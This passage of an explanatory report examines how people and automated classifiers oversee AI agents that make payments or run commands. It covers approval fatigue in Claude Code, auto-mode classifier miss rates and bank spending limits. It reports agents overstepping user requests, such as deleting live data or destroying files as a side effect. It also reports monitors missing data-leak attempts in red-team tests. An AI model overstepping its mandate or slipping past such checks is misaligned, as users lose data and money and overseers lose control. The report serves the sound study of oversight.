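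Because the exemptions are optional, a bank could test whether and how much authentication reduces fraud. It could take online payments that qualify as low-risk, ask for authentication on a random half of them, and compare the fraud in the two halves. Without such a test, the twofold difference shouldn't be read as the size of the effect. Authentication very likely has some effect, though, because a thief who has only a card number can't pass the check.

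The figure for payments started by merchants, €120, is the most relevant to agents that buy under advance authorisation. It is about a third higher than the €91 for all remote card payments. The difference isn't alarming, and it is weak evidence about agents' errors, since a wrong purchase by an honest agent isn't fraud.

### Fraud that the customer approves

Suppose a caller claims to be from a customer's bank, tells her that criminals are emptying her account, and persuades her to move €2,000 to a "safe" one. The bank's app shows her the correct amount and payee. She approves the transfer with her own phone and fingerprint, so the check works as intended even though the money goes to the caller.

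Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Total credit transfer fraud also grew, so the value of transfers involving manipulation rose by roughly 40%, to nearly €1.9 billion. Manipulation accounted for only about 9% of remote card fraud, where thieves can often use stolen details without involving the victim.

A user can approve an agent's mistake in much the same way. If the agent tells her that it has found the flight she wanted, she already believes the payment is right when she sees the bank's screen. The screen confirms the amount and the airline, which were not in doubt. The agent doesn't intend to deceive her, but she approves the payment for the same reason as the victim of the phone call.

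One remedy is to give the customer information that doesn't come from the caller. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check before a transfer whether the payee's name matches the account number, and UK banks make a similar check. A warning that the "safe" account belongs to a stranger may well make her stop. But a skilled caller can tell her in advance to expect the warning and ignore it.

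The customer's approval also affects who bears the loss. Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into making the payment, according to the EBA (2025). For card payments, their share was 38%. The UK, by contrast, has required banks since October 2024 to refund most victims of such scams up to £85,000. This gives banks a good reason to question a transfer even after the customer has approved it.

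### Three people and $900 million

Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money, which repaid the whole outstanding loan about three years early.

The easiest way to pay the interest through Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to divert the principal, the sum originally borrowed, into an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. If they diverted it incorrectly, Flexcube would send out the principal as well.

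The screen for this step listed several parts of the payment, each with a box to tick and a space for an account number. Staff ticked "PRINCIPAL" and entered the internal account, but left "FRONT" and "FUND" unticked. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary, explains that they needed to select those two as well. "PRINCIPAL" seems to do exactly what the staff wanted, and nothing about the words "FRONT" and "FUND" suggests that they also control where the principal goes.

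Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. An employee of a contractor in India entered it, a colleague there checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The trial court found in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) that all three believed that setting "PRINCIPAL" was enough. The manager wrote in his approval, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash," referring to the internal "wash" account. He had checked where the principal was going, but he misunderstood the screen in the same way as the two people before him.

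Flexcube then displayed a last warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The warning didn't include the amount, and everybody expected the interest to leave the bank, so it gave them no new information.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule that lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it had no notice of the mistake when the money arrived. The trial court agreed in February 2021. The transfers matched the outstanding principal and interest to the penny, and the judge thought it would have been almost irrational to suspect that a bank like Citibank had paid that much by accident.

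In September 2022, a federal appeals court overturned the ruling, and the lenders had to return the $500 million (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case*, 2022). The court held that the lenders should have questioned the surprising payment, and that in any case Revlon did not yet owe them the principal. Citibank had been without the money for two years, and its right to recover it depended on New York law and the terms of Revlon's loan.

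### Why a fourth approver would hardly have helped

Requiring more approvals makes payments safer if the approvers miss errors independently, because they are then unlikely to all miss the same error. Suppose each approver catches half of the errors. Two approvers would together miss only a quarter.

Now suppose that 40% of errors come from a misunderstanding that everyone in the team shares. Nobody catches those, however careful they are. The share of errors that two people miss is then

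0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.55

or 55%. With ten people it is still slightly above 40%. The extra eight approvers make ordinary slips very rare, but they don't reduce the shared errors at all.

A fourth approver at Citibank would have seen the same three boxes, probably after the same training, along with an email saying that the principal was staying in the bank. They could have caught a mistyped account number, but to catch the actual error they would have needed to know what the "FRONT" and "FUND" boxes did, or to see a figure that didn't depend on anyone's understanding of the boxes.

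Citibank could have compared the total about to leave the bank, $900 million, with the $7.8 million it had received from Revlon for the payment. A simple program could have made this comparison without any information about loans and stopped the transfer until somebody explained the difference.

The same problem arises if a company uses two AI agents to check each other's purchases. If both read the product page and misunderstand the same phrase, the second agent's approval provides very little protection against errors. It provides more if the second agent works from the original request or compares the order with the company's past purchases.

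### A $444 billion basket and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell shares worth $58 million. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

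The trader was selling a "basket", a group of shares that together follow a stock market index. The order form accepted the basket's size either in dollars or in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). One unit cost about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the value before continuing, but the field that should have shown it depended on a price feed that wasn't working that morning. The software used a price of −1 instead, multiplied it by 58 million, and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

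A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of the warnings reported hard blocks, which are limits that a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. One soft block was meant to flag any basket worth more than $100 million. It appeared, but because of the missing price it said that the software could not find the basket's value. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all".

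By then, the hard blocks had removed 58 of the largest orders. The trader clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the number of remaining orders and their correct total value, about $196 billion, some 3,400 times what the trader intended.

| What happened | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | None | $444bn |
| Hard blocks remove very large individual orders | $248bn | $196bn |
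| Trader passes the warnings and the final confirmation | None | $196bn |
| Trading system rejects orders with missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | $163bn | $24.6bn |
| Trader cancels after about 14 minutes | Everything unsold | $1.4bn already sold |

The values are rounded. The notices show that the automatic controls did far better than the human ones. The two pop-ups that called for a decision stopped nothing. Simple limits blocked more than half of the basket before it reached the trading system, and further controls suspended most of what remained.

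The trading system also helped limit the damage by dividing each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so most of the shares were still unsold when the trader cancelled. The sale still coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares within five minutes, and the error cost the firm $48 million.

The staff who watched for such problems didn't stop the sale either. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader submitted the basket. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. While the shares were being sold, its staff were calling other traders and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent its first email about the incident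 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

At 09:07, a separate system for measuring risk showed a position of −$800 million, and growing, where the trader expected about +$1.1 billion. That system used the trades that had taken place, so its figure didn't depend on the broken price. The trader noticed the error alone as soon as this second, independent figure was available, although three people at Citibank in 2020 had missed a much smaller error of $900 million while looking at one misleading screen.

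The trader was careless to ignore the correct total of $196 billion in the final box. But the trader had just seen −58,000,000 in the value field, and had then dismissed hundreds of messages with one click. The PRA criticised the pop-ups because traders could click through them so easily, and a trader who often does so will probably pay less attention to the next one.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it rejected any basket above $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire order. The firm added the block 11 days after the incident and cut the limit on individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

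The new block, set at $4 billion, would not stop a trader who accidentally added a zero and tried to sell $580 million instead of $58 million. A tighter limit would catch that error but would also stop legitimate large sales. Hard limits are therefore most useful for stopping orders too large to be reasonable, while catching smaller errors still depends on a person reading a warning.

### Nine pizzas within a bank's limits

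A British trial in November 2026 gave an AI agent a hard limit of this kind. The agent, for the pizza chain Papa John's, paid for nine mini margheritas directly from a customer's bank account, without a card. Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer ran the trial in an FCA programme for testing new products under supervision, according to TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it*.

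The customer told the agent about the occasion and the group's dietary requirements. The agent suggested what to buy, the group confirmed the order, and the agent requested the payment. The agent never received the customer's banking password and could request only payments within per-transaction and monthly limits. The bank enforced these limits, so the agent could not have exceeded them even if it had misread an instruction or followed a malicious one.

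The group's review and the spending limit catch different errors. The group could notice a wrong topping, which no spending limit would catch. If the agent had ordered 900 pizzas, the limit should have stopped the payment even if nobody had read the order. TechRadar also reports that customers set a limit for each merchant and approve payments in their banking app. If the app shows only the amount and the merchant, that extra approval would do little to catch a wrong pizza.

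One small order isn't enough to judge how well this works, because a customer will read a list of nine identical pizzas more easily than a weekly grocery order with 60 items.

TrueLayer, which sells payments made directly from bank accounts, argues that they suit agents better than cards do. The bank limits are an advantage, but card customers often have better ways to get their money back when goods don't arrive or aren't what they ordered. In the UK, for example, a credit card company is usually jointly liable with the shop for purchases above £100 and up to £30,000. A direct bank payment has no such protection, which matters much more for a laptop than for a pizza.

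### The banks' warnings

Two months before the trial, a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America had warned that AI shopping agents were developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. As ConsumerAffairs reported, citing Reuters, the banks worried that agents would ask for card details and type them directly into websites, or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also said customers might not know whom to contact when an automated purchase went wrong.

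The banks asked for clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and better protection of customers' information. Disclosure would probably help them detect fraud. Banks often spot a stolen card from unusual purchases, and an agent that buys from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning may look like a thief. A bank that knows the customer uses an agent can better judge whether such a purchase is fraudulent. But a thief could also claim to be an agent, so the bank needs some proof that the customer appointed the agent.

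Banks have a financial interest in who pays for an agent's mistakes. In October, Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL reported that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others had warned that customers may have to pay if they authorised an agent and it misunderstood them. US federal rules let customers challenge unauthorised card charges and certain billing errors, but a purchase by an agent that the customer appointed may not count as either.

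The rules on electronic transfers from US bank accounts partly support the banks. If a customer gives another person her card or password and permission to use it, and that person spends more than she allowed, she is liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. The rule was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it isn't clear that software counts as a person. If it does, a customer who told her AI agent to spend no more than $100 would bear the loss from a $400 purchase, unless the bank had agreed to enforce the $100 limit.

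ConsumerAffairs advises people to require approval before every purchase, set firm spending limits, and check the seller, item, quantity and total themselves. It also suggests keeping a copy of the instructions they gave the agent. The bank's record will usually show that the customer approved a $400 payment to an airline, but only her instructions will show that she asked for a flight in May.

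## Approval prompts in Claude Code: what happens when people are asked often

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software. It reads and changes files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Although it isn't a shopping agent, it is relevant here because its maker, Anthropic, has published unusually detailed figures on how people respond when an agent asks for approval many times a day. OpenAI's confirmation scores measure only how reliably its agents ask.

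### A strict rule and a lot of clicking

Claude Code originally could read files freely but had to ask before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Reading a file changes nothing, whereas a command can delete a database or publish a company's secrets. But most commands are harmless, so most requests concerned actions that aren't binding in any useful sense. A shopping agent with an equally strict rule would ask before putting each item in the cart. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

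Users approved 93% of approval prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The refusal rate thus fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic had also introduced an alternative to the prompts in March, so the people still answering them in August may not have been typical of the earlier users.

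To judge whether users pay attention to approval prompts, one has to know how they respond to dangerous requests. A high overall approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. Users who approve 97% would then be refusing mostly safe requests. Users sometimes refuse safe commands because they are unhelpful, so a refusal doesn't show that they noticed a danger.

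Many users also seem to have lost patience with the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic had earlier analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users in that study approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a "steady accumulation of trust", but it could equally be fatigue, which would produce the same numbers.

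### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time, but 76.6% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Respondents seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which protects them only if risky requests look different from the rest.

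Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing the finished code does not reveal every harmful command an agent ran, since a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

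Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and few people overstate their own carelessness, so the true figures are probably higher.

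### One dangerous command in a session

For its August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was testing their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command had no effect.

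The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its alternative to the prompts, in which a second AI model called a classifier decides whether an action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
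|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands. With only six such refusals, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as the classifier. The extra approvers at Citibank were of little use for a similar reason.

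People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

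Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already formed the habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared.

### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. They were also working in a controlled environment, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer working on her own company's database would presumably refuse more often.

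It also isn't clear how well the testers could understand commands. They are "professional testers" in Anthropic's article but developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes. Even an attentive person who rarely types commands might not see why one is dangerous.

The test may have favored the classifier, which checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. A dangerous command unrelated to the request is easy to catch this way. Real mistakes are usually closer to the request, as when an agent told to tidy up deletes too much. Anthropic also reports an unsafe approval rate of 86.4% without the legitimate approval rate that should go with it, which would show how often testers approved harmless commands.

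A second comparison in the same article uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to such use of their data. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If people follow that advice, the manual sessions contain more work in which serious harm is possible, and the gap is weaker evidence that auto mode reviews actions better than people do.

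Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, because an agent that works longer is worth more to customers and uses more of what Anthropic sells. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes for review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another company article, says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company designed the test and no outsider has repeated it. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed and wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks.

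An independent experiment found people much more vigilant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, including spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately stopped 59.7% of those seven, slightly more than the roughly 54% stopped in the group whose agent had an automated reviewer.

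That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and several differences could explain it. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which described easily understood consequences in plain language. More than a third of the actions were wrong, so people probably looked harder, as in Hossain and colleagues' study. Anthropic's testers met one bad command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to using an agent that usually gets things right. The human catch rate clearly varies, and 13.6% is probably near the bottom of its range.

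### The classifier's errors

The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A person answering an approval prompt often has only the agent's own account to rely on.

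Anthropic published these error rates for the version it launched in March:

| Test | Number of actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which an agent overstepped | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on the fewest cases. Nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's dots can make the same mistake when they rely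 on an earlier permission.

Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. However, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had requested but that destroyed data as a side effect. Checking each command against the request did not reveal the problem, because the two matched. A person would probably have approved both commands too.

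### When the decision goes back to a person

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can also require a prompt for particular actions, regardless of the classifier's result.

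These prompts are rare and appear when something has gone wrong, so people have more reason to read them. But the rule is based on the number of blocked actions, regardless of the stakes. If the classifier allows a disastrous action, the user never sees a prompt for it. Applied to purchases, the same rule might prompt the user after three blocked orders for printer paper but not before an order for an $800 printer.

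Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and some of its keenest users still make a few decisions themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every step by hand when the agent works on live systems. A manager at the health company Garner doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people. Many shopping agents start with a similar rule.

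### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything, and it then normally waits for the user to approve the plan. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Many of the rejected plans are probably ordinary revisions of a first draft, because one of the choices on the screen is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that users are 13 times as attentive to plans.

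Still, the difference shows that people engage with plans. A plan comes once, before work begins, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which the user has an opinion about. A prompt for a single command shows a technical step whose purpose the user may have forgotten. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while prompts for single commands, by far the most common kind, give the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command without its effect on the files.

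Nobody seems to have tested how many people notice dangerous steps planted in plans, so we don't know whether approving plans catches more errors. Plan approval also can't catch errors that arise later, when the agent departs from the plan or the situation changes. A traveller asked to approve "book the cheapest direct flight in May" can correct the month, but she hasn't seen the flight.

### Earlier research on warnings

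The problem is older than AI agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that users paid limited attention to the screens listing the permissions an Android app requested, and understood them poorly. Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that people's responses to browser security warnings varied a great deal from one warning to another. Salerno and colleagues draw on this research and on later work showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

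These studies are dated because phone and browser screens have changed several times since. They also concern different decisions. A browser warning is usually rare and interrupts someone on the way to a page, whereas a Claude Code prompt is part of the work and may come every minute. The browser research is more encouraging than the phone research because it suggests that people don't ignore every warning and that a warning's design affects what they do. Habituation helps explain how a Citigroup trader could dismiss 711 warnings with one click.

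### An agent that makes many small purchases

A classifier can recognise a command that wipes a database as dangerous without knowing much about the user, because it would harm almost anyone. Whether a purchase is wrong can depend on the buyer, as when someone who takes a size 9 shoe is about to order a size 8. An automated check on purchases would therefore miss many errors that the buyer could easily see. Because buyers can see these errors and have their own money at stake, the human catch rate for purchases is probably well above 13.6%, and the rate for an automated check may be well below 89%.

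Even so, asking about every small purchase is hard to justify. Suppose a household's agent makes 100 purchases a month at $15 each, two of them wrong, and each approval takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time. The approvals cost $20 a month. They save about $4 if the user catches 13.6% of the errors, and $18 if the user catches 60%, like the participants in Yan's experiment. Both amounts are less than the approvals cost.

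Suppose the agent also makes five purchases a month at $200 each, with the same error rate. Asking about those five costs $1 and saves $2.72 at the lower catch rate or $12 at the higher one. It would make sense to ask only about these, and she would probably read five prompts a month more carefully than 105. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, based on simulations that assume each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The paper also supports setting a limit on total spending.

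The household could also approve its small purchases in a weekly batch. The agent would fill a cart during the week and show the list and total on Friday. As with a plan, the household would see the list before anything happens and could easily send it back with changes. However, some orders would be delayed by up to a week, and people are likely to skim a list of 25 items, so the agent could put unfamiliar products and unusual quantities at the top.

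The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single working sessions. A shopper who answers 50 prompts over two weeks has time to recover between them, so her attention may decline less, or more slowly. Anthropic's method would be a good way to test this. A company could give testers a budget, let them keep whatever they don't spend, have them approve purchases over several weeks, and change one item on the screen to something they never asked for.

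## An experiment on supervising an agent's bookings and payments

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on supervising errands that anyone can follow, unlike the technical commands that Anthropic's testers reviewed. In it, 248 people used an AI agent for six tasks, including booking flights and paying off a credit card, and the researchers varied how much control each person had. People who could intervene fixed some of the agent's mistakes but added some of their own, and they became no better at telling a right result from a wrong one.

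### Planning first, then acting

The agent wrote a numbered plan in ordinary English, then carried it out one main step at a time. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulation, so it made no real payments or airline bookings.

One group of 63 people could change nothing, 61 people could edit the plan, 64 could control the agent's actions, and 60 could do both. Those who could edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, but nobody could return to the plan once the agent had started acting on it.

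People who controlled the actions saw a card before each one, with details such as the amount of a transfer. They could click "Proceed", tell the agent what to change, or choose a different action and fill in the details themselves. They then saw the result and could make the agent try again. Clicking "Proceed" on a payment is confirmation in the usual sense, but participants also had to click it for harmless searches.

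The study grouped its six tasks by risk, based on a pilot in which nine people rated ten tasks. The three riskier tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card and booking a television repair. The other three were setting alarms, booking a return flight and planning a week in Japan. All the riskier tasks began with a flawed plan and the others with a correct one, so the study can't separate the effect of high stakes from that of a bad plan.

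The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and compared the agent's actions with a correct list, ignoring harmless extras such as a second flight search. After each stage, they asked participants whether they trusted that stage to produce a correct outcome. "Calibrated trust" is the share of cases in which people trusted something correct or distrusted something wrong. At the end, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. They earned a bonus of 5p for each high-quality plan and each correct result, up to 60p over the six tasks, on top of their hourly pay.

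### Repairs and new mistakes

The table shows how often the agent ended up doing the task correctly.

| Task | No control | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
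| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages are close, and the differences between them could be due to chance. He and colleagues had predicted that control over either stage would improve both trust and results, but none of these four predictions held across the tasks. The results for individual tasks are more informative.

Checking the actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The agent's plan was to show the user several routes and ask her to choose. But it usually picked a route itself, one that did not match the request, and booked hotels for it. People who could edit only the plan had nothing to fix, because the plan was right. Those who checked the actions got a correct result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for people with no control.

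Checking the actions appeared to correct about 18% of the failures. This is only a rough estimate of the catch rate, because it compares different people and subtracts any errors the checkers introduced from those they corrected. It is close to the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers and far below the 59.7% in Yan's experiment.

On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when people left it alone, but only 75% of the time when they could edit its plan. The plan started with a perfect grade of 5, and the average fell to 4.3 in the group that could edit it. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added 183 and split 126. One complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". People tidying up a long plan can easily remove a detail the software needs, which may have happened here.

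In the television repair task, deleting a step could prevent an error. The plan's last step was to notify the user, but the agent had no action for sending a notification. In the run that the paper prints, the agent submitted the repair request a second time instead. Editing still lowered the average quality of this plan, so many participants either missed the problem or caused another one.

The flight request mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday but asked for flights from London to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. Unless tomorrow was that Wednesday, a human assistant would have queried the date. The study counted tomorrow's flights as correct, so changing the booking to fit the meeting would have made it wrong.

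The credit card figures need some caution. According to the paper's appendix, the agent could not complete this task correctly because its plan had no step for looking up the full card number. That is hard to reconcile with the 78% success rate when nobody intervened.

### A currency exchange with one trade missing

In the currency task, the user asked the agent to make two trades, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The two main steps of the agent's plan were to log in to the account and to make the trades, with both trades listed in detail under the second step.

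The software turned each main step into exactly one action. The agent therefore logged in, bought the euros and stopped. None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan as written got a correct result, including the 64 who approved every action.

Those 64 people would have seen correct actions on both cards, one for the login and one for buying 10,000 euros. No card for selling dollars appeared because the agent never proposed it. They could replace an action but could not add one. Asking a person to confirm each proposed action gives them no chance to object to a missing one, much as the shopper who signed the AP2 mandate was never asked about a delivery date.

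People who could edit the plan could have fixed the problem by splitting step 2 into two steps. About 14 of those 121 people ended up with both trades. The tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, but forgetting it is understandable because the plan plainly mentioned both trades. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 89% of those with no control and 80% of those who would approve the actions said they trusted the plan.

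People had less reason to trust the result, because the request was for two trades and the agent had made only one. Yet 52% of the people with no control trusted it, as did 56% of those who had approved each step. Watching the agent act made some people suspicious, but having to click "Proceed" apparently didn't increase suspicion.

### Trust, confidence and effort

Across all six tasks, calibrated trust in the plan was 50% or 51% in every group, about the same as chance. This figure probably understates how well people judged the plans. The researchers counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan scored below 5, but they had asked people whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. The credit card plan scored 3, yet the agent usually succeeded with it, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome.

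Calibrated trust in the result is a fairer measure, and it also varied little, from 64% to 66%. The comparison excludes cases where a participant had made the plan worse. People who used automated assistants more were slightly worse at judging results, although the link is weak.

Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who controlled both stages had the heaviest workload. Participants were most confident when they couldn't change anything. Their confidence was partly justified, since the agent did about as well without them, but it didn't help them find the missing trade.

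This problem seems to persist with newer agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents doing tasks for them. The participants ran tests and inspected the outputs, but often didn't obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while the share of defects they found varied widely. A developer who records only whether users looked at a result would therefore learn little about whether they could have caught an error.

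### How far the results apply

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared in 2025. Even with a perfect plan, it failed about a third of the time, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or proposed no valid action. Current agents make fewer such errors and would probably carry out both trades. But people may not have become better supervisors, and they have less reason to check an agent that is nearly always right.

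The participants were also working from someone else's request. To notice that the route through Japan was wrong, they had to compare it with a paragraph listing seven places, two travel times and a hotel budget. A real traveller would probably catch more errors, because she would know which sights she most wanted to see and would have her own money at stake rather than a 5p bonus.

Each person did six short tasks in one sitting of about half an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of successful bookings, when approval has become a habit. The participants may also have been unusually alert because they knew their job was to supervise. Testing the same tasks with a current model and people's own travel plans would be worthwhile, though expensive.

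### Making people think before they see the answer

Several years before this experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features meant to make people reason for themselves and examine AI advice more critically. One design made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI system's recommendation, and another made them wait for it.

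People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system only explained its recommendations. This makes sense, because people can accept an explanation as passively as the advice itself. But someone who has already written down a different answer has to decide which of the two is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the designs involved a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they trusted and liked the system. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others, so the users who click through screens fastest may gain least. Liu and colleagues note that forced thinking can also lead people to reject sound advice.

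In a recent medical trial that varied the order in a similar way, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 clinicians to work on diagnoses with an AI that gave either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both orders produced better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. A human reviewer needs more than a change of order to improve on a system that good.

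### When a person and an AI system do worse together

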